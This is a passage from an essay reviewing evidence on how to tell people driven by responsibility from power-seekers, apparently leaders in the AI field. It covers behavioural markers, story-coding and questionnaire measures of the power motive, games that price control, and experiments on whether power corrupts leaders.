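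Almost all of these results concern what followers do or how much they trust the leader. Ratings of commitment to the group come closest to a judgement of motive, but when experimenters decide whether a leader makes a sacrifice, the leader has no real motive for followers to judge. In *When leaders sacrifice*, Hoogervorst, De Cremer and colleagues (2012) examined what leads to sacrifice, noting that earlier research had looked only at its effects. In two field studies, leaders who felt that they belonged to their group made more sacrifices, although this depended on how powerful they felt. The same interaction between power and belonging appeared in a further experiment when the situation called for cooperation, but not when it called for competition. So sacrifice does seem to reveal something about how a leader feels towards a group. However, a leader can feel that they belong to a company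 without caring about the problem it works on, and leaders of rival companies often face competitive situations.

### Persistence

When an unsolved problem stops bringing recognition, people who worked on it for the recognition have less reason to stay than people who want it solved. Persistence is also hard to fake, because nobody can quickly produce a ten-year record of work on an obscure subject. Most ambitious people would find a faster way to get ahead.

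Some people persist because of sunk costs. A researcher who has spent fifteen years on a method may defend it mainly because abandoning it would make those years feel wasted. Others persist because they lack better options, enjoy the work, or have built their identity around it.

How someone responds to a rival's more promising approach shows whether they are attached to the problem or to their past effort. Someone who cares about the problem should be willing to switch to the new approach, help the rival or even close their own organisation. Someone attached to their past effort will look for faults in the rival's work. Another good test is news that the problem is less serious than people thought. It should come as a relief, but somebody whose income and standing depend on the danger may find reasons to dismiss it.

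Years of work should count for more if they brought little money or attention at the time. Suppose two people have each worked on AI safety for fifteen years, but the first worked in an area that attracted money and attention only in the last five, while the second worked in a well-funded area from the start. The first person's ten unrewarded years are good evidence against power-seeking, whereas the second person's record provides almost no such evidence. Even unrewarded years could have been a gamble on the field becoming important. That is reasonable to suspect of someone who joined two years before the boom, but less plausible for someone who joined twenty years before it, when a power-seeker had many better bets.

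Thousands of people spend their lives on obscure subjects, and a few of those subjects suddenly become valuable, so some people gain influence without having looked for it. Their early persistence is sound evidence about what they wanted then, but poor evidence about how they will handle influence, because they had never had any.

### Taking credit and gaming metrics

A responsibility-driven person does not need credit for a solution. They also have a reason to protect the ways a field decides who deserves credit, because money and authority will go to the wrong people if those fail. A power-seeker benefits from getting credit whether or not they deserve it. Ways of taking undeserved credit include putting one's name on others' work, leaving out contributors, claiming to have been first, and improving a measured score without improving what it is supposed to measure.

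People can claim too much in good faith. If three collaborators each honestly believe they did half of the work, their claims add up to 150%. Some systems also put people at a disadvantage if they don't inflate their results. When funders count publications, a scientist who refuses to split one good paper into three may lose the laboratory to someone who does. A company whose rivals all tune their products to a popular benchmark will look worse if it doesn't.

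Observers should therefore compare a person with others under the same pressure. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of responsibility-driven people and 90% of power-seekers in a field exaggerate their results a little. Seeing someone do this lowers the probability that they are responsibility-driven only slightly, from 30% to about 28%. If 2% of responsibility-driven people and 10% of power-seekers would take a junior colleague's discovery, seeing someone do that lowers the probability from 30% to about 8%. An observer who groups both behaviours as "gaming the system" misses that the second is much stronger evidence of power-seeking.

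How people act once the pressure lifts is also useful evidence. A scientist who exaggerated results to survive in the field can stop after getting a permanent post, and can support reforms that would make exaggerating pointless. Someone who keeps exaggerating, or who opposes the reforms, has a weaker excuse.

Dated drafts, code histories and old messages can often show who did what. Subordinates usually know more about this than superiors, because people who steal credit have reason to hide it from those whose approval they want. Public generosity is a poor substitute for these records, since thanking the team is easy and makes a leader look gracious. It is much harder for a leader to acknowledge that a competitor had the idea first.

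Some people manipulate a metric to win resources for a cause they believe in. They aren't doing it for status, but other people still can't rely on their results.

### Changing causes, following fashion and courting the powerful

Power-seekers can switch causes easily, but people trying to do good also switch, sometimes more often than others, because they compare causes and go where they think they can help most. A doctor who leaves cancer research for pandemic preparedness may have sensibly concluded from widely read reports that the move would do more good.

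An observer can learn very little from a single move. Ordinary reprioritising should sometimes lead to a less rewarding cause, so if someone has moved four times, always into the area that had just received the most funding, need can explain the pattern only if need and money coincided every time. How a person leaves is also evidence. Someone who cared about the old problem will usually find a successor, hand over the data and stay curious about the work, while someone who was there for the rewards has no reason to do any of this.

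Attention to fashion is even harder to interpret. Anyone who has to hire people or raise money needs to know what is fashionable, and some subjects are fashionable because they have become urgent. Grant applicants often describe old work in new vocabulary, and the work may not have changed. An observer should compare what the person did before and after the subject became fashionable, and check whether they kept working on it after the fashion passed. People can also pretend to ignore fashion without losing much influence, since contrarians can have large and loyal audiences.

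Working with powerful people regardless of their ethics or competence resembles coalition-building, although it looks like stronger evidence of power-seeking. Somebody who wants a safety law has to deal with the legislators in office, including incompetent and dishonest ones. That person should be able to say what the alliance is for, and there should be terms they won't accept. If the ally blocks the law, a responsible person has a reason to end the alliance, whereas a power-seeker has a reason to stay as long as the ally is useful.

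Dates also help. If someone's public praise for a politician begins in the month of an election victory and ends with the next defeat, it was probably about the office rather than the person. Private advice is harder to assess, because someone who flatters a minister in public may be arguing with them in private. Some responsible people do this, but nearly everyone who flatters a minister claims to, so the claim alone is weak evidence of responsibility.

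Powerful people control most of what a power-seeker wants, so a power-seeker would give up a lot by avoiding them altogether. Someone who consistently passed up good opportunities to approach them is therefore unlikely to be seeking power. Having alliances with powerful people is much less informative.

### What observers infer, and how often they are right

A common way to misread even a good marker is to treat any personal benefit as proof of bad character. *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) reports four experiments on how people judge someone who does good and profits from it.

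In the first, 162 adults read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Readers who were told she worked at a homeless shelter rated him as less moral (an average of 4.75 on a nine-point scale) than readers who were told she worked in a coffee shop (5.62). A third group read both versions and rated him about equally moral in each (5.11 and 5.33), though they recognised that the work at the shelter did more good.

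In the second experiment, 93 people imagined hiring one of two fundraisers, one of whom would raise more money but take a larger fee. Participants acting for a charity were willing to have it forgo an average of about $173,000 to keep that fundraiser from profiting, while participants raising the same sums for a corporation gave up an average of about $59,000 to avoid hiring him.

Newman and Cain think this happens because people who see someone do good for selfish reasons imagine the same deed done unselfishly, and the person falls short by comparison, whereas they don't imagine any good deed when someone is merely selfish. The third experiment tested this by asking 145 participants to rate a businessman who wanted more customers. They rated him at 5.70 if he gave millions to charity for this purpose and 6.34 if he spent the money on advertising. When the researchers pointed out that he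 could have done the other thing, the order reversed, to 6.53 for charity and 5.49 for advertising.

In the fourth experiment, 206 people rated the clothing company Gap, which had run a real campaign giving half of the profits on certain products to fight disease. People who read only about the donation rated the company's morality at 7.12. Those who were also reminded that Gap kept the other half rated it at 5.93, about the same as the 5.86 from people who had not heard of the campaign. When the reminder was followed by the fact that Gap did not have to donate anything, the rating was 6.91. So the reminder about profit cancelled the moral credit for the campaign but did not make Gap seem less moral than a company with no campaign, although people did like it less. Ratings of how selfish and manipulative the company seemed, the nearest thing to a judgement of motive, did not differ reliably.

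These studies are small, and several of the key differences are only just statistically significant or fall slightly short. Readers in the first were also told outright that the man was acting from self-interest, so it measured what they thought of a known motive, not whether they could work one out. Still, the studies suggest that it is more useful to compare a well-paid leader of a safety organisation with the other people who might realistically have the job than with a saint who does it for nothing, even though the second comparison comes more naturally.

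Newman and Cain also cite research showing that donors get less credit when they have a personal connection to the cause. For example, a parent might fund research into their own child's disease. Discounting the gift may be reasonable when judging how altruistic the parent is in general, but it would be a mistake when judging whether they want this problem solved, since they have an excellent reason to.

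Another possible cue is whether someone stops to calculate before doing the right thing. *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments with economic games. In one, participants could choose whether to learn exactly what cooperating would cost them, and in the other, the experimenters recorded how long participants thought about the cost. In both, people were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could see how they decided. Observers trusted the uncalculating cooperators more, and those cooperators did behave more trustworthily.

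This would be one of the few results in which observers use a cue correctly, but it hasn't held up well. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments from one journal, including this one. They tested this one with 1,826 participants, up from 735, and found no statistically significant effect. They tested only one central result from each paper, so the other findings might still be true. The later experiments by Engeler and Raihani give clearer support to the finding about how trustworthy such people are than to the finding about how observers see them.

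Another reason to doubt speed as a cue is that Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, found no good evidence that making people decide quickly causes them to cooperate more. People who choose to decide quickly may still be different, but the finding doesn't support the idea that everyone's first response is the generous one. Careful calculation is also part of the job for someone who controls a dangerous technology, so an observer who mistook it for coldness would choose the wrong people.

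Meeting someone in person may not help much either. Some theorists have proposed that feelings such as sympathy produce outward signs that are hard to fake, so that cooperative people can recognise each other. But *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* found that people could not pick out those who would later exploit others. A short conversation between strangers is a weaker test than years of working together, but it is close to what an investor or journalist gets at a first meeting.

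Most experiments in this area measure trust in the actor, and some may not even measure that. In the standard trust game, one player hands money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. *Disentangling trust from cooperation (2025)* argues that such games confuse trust with cooperation, which can have other causes. For example, a player might hand over the money because they like to gamble. The paper proposes treating trust as reduced monitoring, so that people who trust someone check on them less. This is closer to the decision a board or regulator faces. It also shows the harm a mistake could do, since a power-seeker who successfully imitates the markers will get less scrutiny.

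### Ranking the markers

Without measured frequencies, any ranking of the markers is a judgement. For the behaviours that suggest power-seeking, a power-seeker fakes responsibility by holding back, and the cost of faking is whatever they would have gained. A reasonable order, from the most expensive to fake to the cheapest, is:

| Marker of responsibility | Cost to a power-seeker of faking it | How often it misfires | Commonest source of error |
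| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gives up office or control for ethical reasons, with no way back | Very high | Sometimes | The person was about to lose the position, or a responsible person stays because the successor looks worse |
| Works on a problem for years without reward | High | Sometimes | Sunk costs, or a lack of better options |
| Doesn't court whoever holds power | High | Often | Ordinary coalition-building looks like opportunism |
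| Doesn't take others' credit or game metrics | Moderate, and lower if nobody asks junior colleagues | Sometimes, but often where everyone has to do it | Competitive pressure, or honest disagreement about who did what |
| Keeps to specific earlier commitments | Moderate | Often | Honest changes of mind look bad, and stubbornness looks good |
| Stays with one cause | Moderate | Often | A responsible person moves to a more important problem |
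| Declines prestige or money | Low for someone with good alternatives | Often | Existing wealth, or holding out for something larger |
| Ignores fashion | Low | Very often | Urgent problems become fashionable, and contrarians have audiences too |

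## Psychological measures of the wish for power

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tried to measure the wish for power more directly than by inferring it from conduct, first by having people write stories and later with questionnaires. More recently, economists have tested who will pay for control over strangers' earnings.

These methods estimate how much a person wants to affect other people, and sometimes for whose benefit, but not whether that person cares about a particular problem, so they measure something slightly different from the two motives in this debate. *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) quotes a 1938 passage in which the philosopher Bertrand Russell came closer to the distinction. He wrote that someone who wants power as a means first has some other desire and then wishes to be able to achieve it, while someone who wants only personal success adopts whatever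 programme seems most likely to bring it. This is the marker about switching causes, which the usual measures of the power motive don't test for. A person who cares intensely about one problem could still get a low power score because they take no particular pleasure in influence.

### Counting power in stories

The oldest method asks people to make up stories about pictures, on the theory that they will give the characters their own concerns, including some they are unaware of. Schultheiss and Brunstein (2002), in *Inhibited Power Motivation and Persuasive Communication*, used six pictures, including a ship's captain, two women in a laboratory and a couple in a nightclub. The 68 participants, German students and workers, wrote about 555 words each. Two trained coders then looked for power images, meaning instances of a character being concerned with having an impact on others, whether through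 forceful action, control, influence or help, or by impressing people or stirring their emotions. Agreement between the coders was 83%, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. Participants produced about four power images on average. The researchers adjusted the scores for length because longer stories have room for more power images.

One person may write that the captain threatens a passenger into silence, and another that he insists on carrying a passenger out of a burning cabin. Both stories can count as power imagery because the coding covers help as well as force. A high score shows that a person often thinks about influence, but not what they would use it for.

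### Personalized and socialized power

The Harvard psychologist David McClelland thought that the wish for power comes in two forms. People with a personalized power motive want to influence others for their own benefit, while those with a socialized power motive want to do so in the service of others. To separate the two, he used a second score called activity inhibition, which he took as a sign of self-restraint. Coders obtain it by counting how often the word "not" appears in the stories, a method that came out of computer analyses of folk tales.

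*Power Is the Great Motivator* (McClelland and Burnham, 1976) describes why measuring inhibition along with the wish for power seemed to work. When people scored high on both, the heroes of their stories tended to use power on someone else's behalf. These people also won election to more offices, controlled their drinking and wanted to serve others. People with high power scores and little inhibition more often were rude, drank too much, tried to exploit others sexually and collected symbols of prestige such as fancy cars. Schultheiss and Brunstein's review of the research also links the inhibited group to success in management, and the uninhibited group to physical violence and rejection of institutional responsibility.

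McClelland and Burnham also studied more than 50 managers in one large American company, judging each by the morale of their subordinates. In research, product development and operations, the wish for power outweighed the wish to be liked in 73% of the better managers but only 22% of the poorer ones. The better managers tended to score high on inhibition too. Managers with a personalized motive could inspire a team, but its members were loyal to the manager as an individual, and the team often became disorganised when the manager left. An outsider can look for this dependence on one person, because someone who wants a problem handled well has a reason to build an organisation that can manage without them.

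Morale is a limited test, since a team can be cheerful while it does harm. A manager's score can also conflict with his reputation, as one of McClelland and Burnham's cases shows. George Prentice (not his real name) was a sales manager with the ideal profile of a high need for power, high inhibition and little need to be liked. His colleagues knew him as a monster who would "walk over his grandmother" to get ahead. McClelland and Burnham say that he cared more about the institution than about personal power, and that his fault was an authoritarian style, which he began to change after a workshop. They may be right, but anyone who had heard only from his colleagues would have classed him as a power-seeker, and it is hard to see what evidence could have shown at the time which view was correct.

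More seriously, counting "not" ignores what a sentence means. "He did not care whom he hurt" raises the inhibition score as much as "he did not want to hurt anyone". Schultheiss and Brunstein define inhibition as restraint in expressing impulses, which is as useful to selfish people as to anyone else. In their experiment, each participant argued a view on animal testing to a stranger on camera. Half had first listened to a tape that helped them imagine the task. Within that half, observers found people who scored high on both power and inhibition the most persuasive, apparently because they spoke fluently, gestured and raised their eyebrows. The other half showed no such effect.

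The sample was small, but the result suggests that the supposedly socialized profile partly reflects social skill, which would make it a risky guide to motive. In Frankel and Kartik's model of gaming, observers can mistake skill at making an impression for the quality they are looking for.

Magee and Langner (2008) examined the two forms of the motive in two studies of decision-making. People with a stronger personalized motive made more antisocial choices in a decision about a conflict, and people with a stronger socialized motive made more prosocial choices in a decision about health care. In both cases, people with more of the relevant motive also felt less need to deliberate. If this holds generally, wanting to help others through power doesn't protect people from overconfidence, and Dai's worry about biased beliefs applies to well-meaning people too.

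Researchers also may not mean the same thing by these terms. *The dominance, prestige, and leadership account of social power motives* (Suessenbach, Loughnan and colleagues, 2019) points out that some researchers define socialized power partly by doubts about one's own influence, while others include only the hope of gaining power. Some, including Magee and Langner, treat unsolicited help as a sign of *personalized* power. By that definition, someone who takes heroic responsibility for a problem nobody asked them to solve would look self-serving.

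### Winter's responsibility score

David Winter, who wrote the manual that Schultheiss and Brunstein used for coding power, also developed a separate score for responsibility. Coders look for characters who:

- apply a moral or legal standard;
- feel an obligation to act;
- show concern for other people;
- worry about the consequences of what they do;
- judge their own conduct critically.

A story in which the captain finds that the lifeboats are unsafe and blames himself for not checking earlier would score for responsibility, whether or not he is interested in power.

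Winter and Nicole Barenbaum reported in 1985 that among people who scored high on responsibility, a strong power motive was associated with responsible uses of influence, such as holding office. Among people who scored low, it was associated with reckless conduct, such as heavy drinking and aggression.

Winter's approach fits the question better than counting negations because it measures responsibility separately from the wish for power. The LessWrong exchange mostly treats evidence for one motive as evidence against the other. If the two vary separately, as Winter's scores allow, a founder may have a great deal of both, and the person to worry about is the one who wants power and has little sense of responsibility. An observer would then need evidence about someone's sense of responsibility as well as evidence that they enjoy influence.

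The outcomes in this research are less helpful for telling responsibility from power-seeking. Holding office is weak evidence of responsible conduct because power-seekers want office too. Drinking and fighting are failures of self-control that a disciplined power-seeker would avoid, and someone could stay sober and polite for twenty years while removing everyone who might overrule them.

### Leaders who never take the test

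Presidents and chief executives seldom write stories for psychologists, but coders can apply Winter's manual to their speeches and interviews. He did this with the inaugural addresses of American presidents, counting images per thousand words so that he could compare long and short speeches. Schultheiss and Brunstein cite research by Winter that links a strong power motive to effective and reputable presidents.

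One objection is that other people write the speeches. Theodore Sorensen, for example, drafted much of John F. Kennedy's inaugural address. The usual defence is that leaders choose their writers and approve the final text, and that a good speechwriter learns what the leader cares about. This is reasonable, but it mostly supports using speeches as evidence of how a leader wants to appear. A skilled writer might remove any sign of a private wish for control before anything else.

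The occasion and subject also affect the score. Suppose that essays about advanced AI average nine power images per thousand words, because the technology could change the world, while business essays average five. A company leader whose essay on AI contains ten per thousand words would seem unusually interested in power if compared with executives writing about business, but close to average among people writing about AI. Comparing people who spoke on the same subject removes some of this distortion, and unscripted answers are better evidence than prepared texts.

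### How stable the scores are

A test of motive is of little use if people get a different result each time. In *The reliability of a Picture Story Exercise measure of implicit motives* (2008), Schultheiss, Liening and Schad had 90 American students write stories about the same eight pictures twice, two weeks apart. The correlation between their two power scores was .39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If such scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of people who scored above the median the first time would do so again, compared with 50% by chance. This is low even for this method. A meta-analysis that the paper cites found average correlations of .60 after a week, .52 after a month and .37 after a year.

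Critics have also objected since the 1970s that a person's score on one picture hardly predicts their score on the next, so the pictures can't all measure one trait. Schultheiss and colleagues reply that people learn to see some situations, but not others, as chances to satisfy a motive. One person might write about power when shown a boxer, and another when shown a ship's captain. Their data give this some support, because each person's pattern across the pictures was moderately stable from one session to the next (average correlations of .21 to .40).

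If they are right, asking where someone wants power may be more useful than asking whether they do. A scientist might have no interest in political office yet be unable to share control of a laboratory. Refusing office would be misleading evidence of how that scientist would run a company. The reply also explains how the method can be valid despite its inconsistency, but it doesn't make one person's score precise. Researchers can use such scores to compare groups, but a board should not use them to choose between two candidates.

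### Dominance, prestige and leadership

Questionnaires ask people about their wishes openly. Suessenbach and colleagues divided the wish for power into three motives and recommend six statements to measure each:

- The *dominance* motive is the wish to coerce others into doing what one wants ("I enjoy bending others to my will").
- The *prestige* motive is the wish for admiration and respect. People who have it feel sad when nobody recognises their talents.
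- The *leadership* motive is the wish to take initiative and responsibility in one's group and direct it to a common goal. People who have it relish opportunities to lead.

They tested the scales on five samples, ranging from 111 students to 550 full-time employees in Britain. The three motives overlap, with correlations of about .4 to .5 in the main sample of 400, but they have different associations:

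| What participants reported (sample size) | Dominance | Prestige | Leadership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreeableness (400) | −.34 | .12 | .11 |
| Verbal aggression (400) | .54 | .14 | .21 |
| Fear of losing reputation (400) | .19 | .56 | .22 |
| Helping others (400) | .04 | .19 | .32 |
| Leading positions in the last five years (400) | .19 | .23 | .42 |
| Moral concern about harm (939) | −.18 | .10 | −.07 |
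| Moral concern about fairness (939) | −.10 | .11 | −.04 |

The prestige results are relevant to anyone who claims to act from responsibility. Suessenbach and colleagues predicted that people who want admiration would claim stronger moral concerns, because a reputation for morality earns admiration. In the combined sample of 939, the prestige motive correlated with all five kinds of moral concern on the questionnaire, at between .10 and .25. The correlations with loyalty, authority and purity were stronger than those with harm and fairness, which were near the bottom of the range.

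These effects are small. If scores follow a bell curve and the correlation is .10, about 53% of people with an above-median wish for prestige would also express above-median concern about harm, compared with 47% of everyone else. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, and even a correlation of .25 would raise it to only about 1.4. Moral language is therefore very weak evidence of vanity, and it will usually be wrong to treat an expression of concern as a bid for admiration.

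The link to costly behaviour was weaker still. The 550 British employees could give some of their £1.20 fee to a charity and see their names on a list of top donors. (The list was fake, and everyone received the full fee.) People with a stronger prestige motive did not give more overall. An exploratory analysis suggested they were somewhat more likely to give something, which is perhaps the cheapest way to look generous. The researchers had planned to compare this with private giving, but they never ran the private version because they reached the largest sample they could afford without a clear result.

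The leadership motive sounds like the responsibility-driven motive, but its questions are much narrower than its definition and mainly measure how much people like being in charge. In the six-item version, people say whether they relish leading, have little interest in it, feel confident directing others, make a good leader, are often the leader, and avoid positions with responsibility over others. No item covers whether they would accept blame, obey a limit, or care about the result if somebody else were in charge. The scale also correlates at .85 with an established questionnaire for the general power motive. High scorers report helping others more, yet they express very slightly less concern about harm.

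The leadership motive correlated with higher rank at work, at .28 among 278 American employees and .47 among the British employees. When the researchers allowed for the overlap between the three motives, only the leadership motive still predicted rank. Wanting to lead might help people rise, but senior people also have more reason to agree that they are often the leader.

### When stories and questionnaires disagree

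The power themes in people's stories usually agree only weakly with what they say on questionnaires about wanting power. McClelland and two co-authors argued in 1989 that stories show what a person finds rewarding, while questionnaires show how that person sees themselves.

McClelland and Burnham illustrate the gap with Ken Briggs (also a pseudonym), a successful salesman who had become a manager. On a questionnaire, he correctly said that his job was to influence other people's success, but his stories scored at about the 15th percentile for need for power. He doubted the test's accuracy until his subordinates' ratings placed his office between the 10th and 15th percentiles on qualities such as clarity and responsibility. He then admitted that he had been miserable in the job for years. The case is weak evidence for the gap, because he could describe his job correctly without wanting to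 do it.

Because the two measures can disagree, a leader's sincere denial of wanting power is weak evidence. A person may sincerely report no interest in power and still find influence deeply satisfying. But the story scores are too unreliable to justify dismissing the denial in a single case. An observer who finds that the two results conflict should mostly become less certain.

### Paying for control over other people's earnings

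People can claim anything on a questionnaire without losing money, so economists have designed games in which control costs money. Pikulina and Tergiman (2019), in *Preferences for Power*, recruited 288 American students. Two players each receive $12.30 by default. The first can pay a fee of up to $2 to set the second player's payment anywhere between $0 and $16.30, but never earns any money by doing so.

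A player might still pay out of kindness or spite, so the second part of the experiment tests for these motives. Suppose someone paid $1 and gave the other player $15, leaving $11.30 for themselves. They then choose between that same outcome and $12.30 each. A player who wanted the other person to have $15 should choose the same outcome again, while one who paid for the pleasure of deciding should take the $12.30, because giving up $1 no longer buys that pleasure.

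About 28% of the students paid only when paying gave them the right to decide, and these students would give up more than a tenth of their potential payoff for that right. Including students who also cared about the other player's earnings, about 36% valued power. This preference for power almost disappeared when the other party was a charity or when paying meant that a computer would set the other player's payment at random. The students seem to have wanted to determine another person's outcome themselves.

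Gomez-Martinez and Herz used a different design with 1,800 people in six countries. They first found two ways of dividing money between strangers that a participant liked equally. They then offered the participant the right to pick one, at a price, instead of leaving the choice to someone else. Since the participant was indifferent between the outcomes, any payment was for the choice itself. Of the 1,514 people for whom they could find a point of indifference, 41.4% were willing to pay, 39.8% were not, and 18.8% would pay to avoid having the choice. Those who paid for control gave up 8.2% of their budget on average.

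The people who paid more for control put less weight on equality when they divided money. They also had more favourable views of strong leaders, army rule, and some groups dominating others. These are correlations across a population, so one purchase isn't enough to identify someone as an authoritarian. Others paid to avoid control, so a person who turns down authority may be doing so out of dislike for power rather than concern about a problem.

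What people do with the control they buy complicates the usual picture of power-seekers. In Pikulina and Tergiman's game, 93.8% of the students who cared about others' earnings always gave the maximum, while those who valued only the power chose amounts across almost the whole range, generous and mean. Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, let participants choose how much control to buy and sorted them by how they used it:

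- 28% were "benevolent": they sometimes raised their partner's earnings and never lowered them.
- 37% were "capricious": they did both, and on balance left their partners slightly better off.
- 10% were "malevolent": they lowered earnings and never raised them.
- 24% were "selfish": they bought control once at most.

Gidseg also ran a version in which players could control only their partner's points, which were worthless. The benevolent players bought as much control over points as over money, so they seem to have bought control largely because they liked having it. That would make them power-seekers by the definitions in this debate, even though they behaved kindly and their partners did well. The malevolent players appear to have cared more about real consequences, since those who played for money first bought much less control over points.

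Answers to personality and demographic questions did not predict which type a person would be. The selfish players seldom sought control but always raised their partner's earnings when they bought it once. Gidseg suggests that these players might make the best power-holders if anyone could identify them.

Together, the games are good evidence that many people value control for itself. In samples like these, roughly a third or more will pay something for it, so the preference is too common to be disqualifying on its own. But the stakes were a few dollars, the other players were anonymous, and the game ended within an hour or so. None of these experiments tracked whether the people who paid for control later sought office or misused it.

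### Generosity with an audience

If people want power partly for the standing it brings, arousing that wish should make them more generous when others can see. Wang, Qu and colleagues tested this with 140 people in *Power motivation arousal promotes prosocial behavior in the dictator game* (2022). Some watched 20 minutes of *The Experiment*, a drama about a simulated prison, to arouse their power motivation, and the rest watched a documentary about China's scenery. They all then divided money between themselves and a girl in need whom they did not know. Either the experimenter was present and recorded the amount, or the participant put the donation in a sealed envelope while alone.

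People who had watched the prison drama gave more when the experimenter was present, but in private, power motivation made no detectable difference. If the 140 participants were split evenly, only about 35 were in each combination of film and setting, and a prison drama may arouse guilt or fear as well as a wish for power. Still, the result fits the reasoning about publicised refusals, in which a widely known good deed can even count against the person who did it. Because the wish for power didn't reduce private giving either, ordinary generosity in private would not have ruled out that wish.

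### Faking the tests

Nearly all of these results come from people who had no reason to lie, and that would change if the tests were used to decide who got power. An applicant for a position of trust is unlikely to agree that they enjoy bending others to their will. Anyone can see which answer to a question about leadership will please an interviewer.

Stories are harder to fake as long as the writer doesn't know what the coders are counting, but the scoring systems are published. A candidate who had read Winter's categories could raise their score by writing about a conscientious captain, and one who had read McClelland could do so by using "not" more often.

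The price of control in the games works against screening, even though it makes them look safer, because a power-seeker who wants to look indifferent only has to decline to pay. They would keep the money and lose a moment's control over a stranger's $12, a trivial sacrifice for someone who hopes to run a company. In Spence's terms, the people the signal is supposed to keep out can easily imitate it.

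The measures would be more useful for testing the behavioural markers than for choosing leaders. Researchers could give them to several hundred people early in their careers, keep the results confidential, and record over the next twenty years who switched causes, took credit for others' work or gave up a position. Even an unreliable test can reveal average differences in a large enough group. Such a study would begin to supply the missing frequencies needed to calculate each likelihood ratio.

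## Experiments that give people power

Experiments can test whether power itself makes people behave worse, and whether good character protects them. Random assignment rules out a selection effect.

### A game with leaders and followers

The most thorough of these tests used real money and gave some participants control over others. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues recruited 478 students at a Swiss business school and randomly appointed 162 of them as leaders. The rest were followers. Each leader made one anonymous decision about how to divide points, worth $5.60 per hundred, between themselves and followers in the same room, who had no say.

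| Leader's choice | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very antisocial (offered to some leaders) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

Leaders saw one option labelled as the default, but the instructions did not call any option prosocial or antisocial. Compared with the default, both antisocial options took a total of six points from the followers for every five they gave the leader, so the group had fewer points overall and they were divided less equally.

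The researchers defined power as having more people under one's control and more ways to impose one's will, so they gave each leader either one follower or three, and either the first three options or all four. They estimated with a statistical model that leaders with one follower and three options had a 39% chance of choosing selfishly. The chance was 61% with three followers, 59% with a fourth option, and 78% with both.

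In a second experiment, Bendahan and colleagues followed 168 leaders through fifteen decisions. Before anyone knew who would lead, the participants said what a responsible leader should do. About 81% chose the default, 16% the prosocial option and 3% the antisocial one. The researchers announced these results, so leaders who later chose selfishly knew they were breaking a norm, which most of them had just endorsed.

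Every leader began with one follower and three options. After five decisions, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and after another five they also got the very antisocial option. The other 96 kept one follower and three options. Leaders earned between $35 and $98, with an average of $59, which is a lot for an experiment with students.

Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option beforehand, 47% of those with low power never chose selfishly in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those with high power. The predicted chance that a high-power leader would make all five choices in a stage selfishly rose from 20% to 25% with the extra followers, and then to 39% with the fourth option. For low-power leaders, it stayed between 13% and 15%. The first increase fell just short of statistical significance, so most of the clear evidence comes from the later stage,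 when the temptation was larger.

More than half of the low-power leaders broke their own stated standard at least once, although each controlled only one stranger's earnings. All the leaders could take money without risking punishment, so the experiment compares a lot of power with a little and can't show how the same people would behave with none.

### Honest leaders

Bendahan and colleagues expected honesty to protect leaders against the effect of power. Participants completed a personality questionnaire with an honesty scale several weeks before the game. Leaders who scored high on honesty made fewer selfish choices at the start, as did leaders who had behaved unselfishly in an earlier game. But power increased selfish choices about as much among honest leaders as among the others.

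Honest leaders still ended up less selfish on average, because they started out less selfish and their selfishness rose by about as much as other leaders' did. The correlation between honesty and selfish choices was −.30 in the first stage and −.22 in the last. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of −.22 means that about 43% of leaders with above-median honesty would make more selfish choices than the median leader, compared with 57% of those below the median. Choosing the more honest of two candidates would therefore help slightly, but that person could still become more selfish in power.

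The study was also too small to rule out that honesty gives moderate protection, though its data count against strong protection. Someone one standard deviation more honest than average could be anywhere from 30% less to 50% more affected by power than the average leader, according to a rough calculation from the study's published estimates.

Testosterone did predict who changed most. Power increased selfish choices more than twice as much among leaders with high levels of the hormone as among those with low levels. Mead, Baumeister and colleagues, in *Power Increases the Socially Toxic Component of Narcissism*, found a similar pattern in 192 people. They told some participants that they would be the "Boss" of a group task, with the right to direct and evaluate the others and divide the rewards. The rest expected equal control. Expecting to be the boss made participants with high testosterone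 more willing to agree, for example, that it is fine to take credit for a subordinate's idea occasionally, but had no such effect on those with low testosterone.

The two results support each other less than they seem to. Mead and colleagues compared men's hormone levels with other men's and women's with other women's, whereas Bendahan and colleagues used raw levels with an adjustment for sex and criticised the other approach. Mead and colleagues also measured only what people said they were willing to do in a group task that never took place. The hormone could have a real influence, but two modest interactions are not enough to justify treating it as a test of character.

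### The same game in another laboratory

In *Does power corrupt the mind?*, Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues repeated the design of the first Swiss experiment, using students at another European university. They analysed the choices of 149 leaders.

| Leader's position | Selfish choices, Bendahan and colleagues (model estimates) | Selfish choices, Giurge and colleagues (counts) |
| --- | --- | --- |
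| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% (10 of 42) |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% (9 of 34) |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% (23 of 43) |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% (14 of 30) |

The fourth option again made leaders more selfish, but having more followers did not. The effect of the fourth option was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included 14 leaders they had excluded because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity. The researchers suggest that leaders who could guess who their followers were may have acted less selfishly. That is plausible, and it would mean that anonymity caused part of the effect.

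One half of the original finding therefore has some independent support, while the other half failed its first close replication. Giurge and colleagues did find a difference in how leaders reasoned. After learning their role and before choosing a payout, leaders considered three moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a fatal overdose to a patient in pain, and rated which considerations mattered most. Leaders with three followers gave less weight to principles of justice and the general good than those with fewer, by 6.6 points on a percentage scale, or about half a standard deviation. This suggests that power can change how people think about matters unrelated to their own payoff, although it did not make these leaders choose more selfishly overall.

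### Changed people or larger temptations

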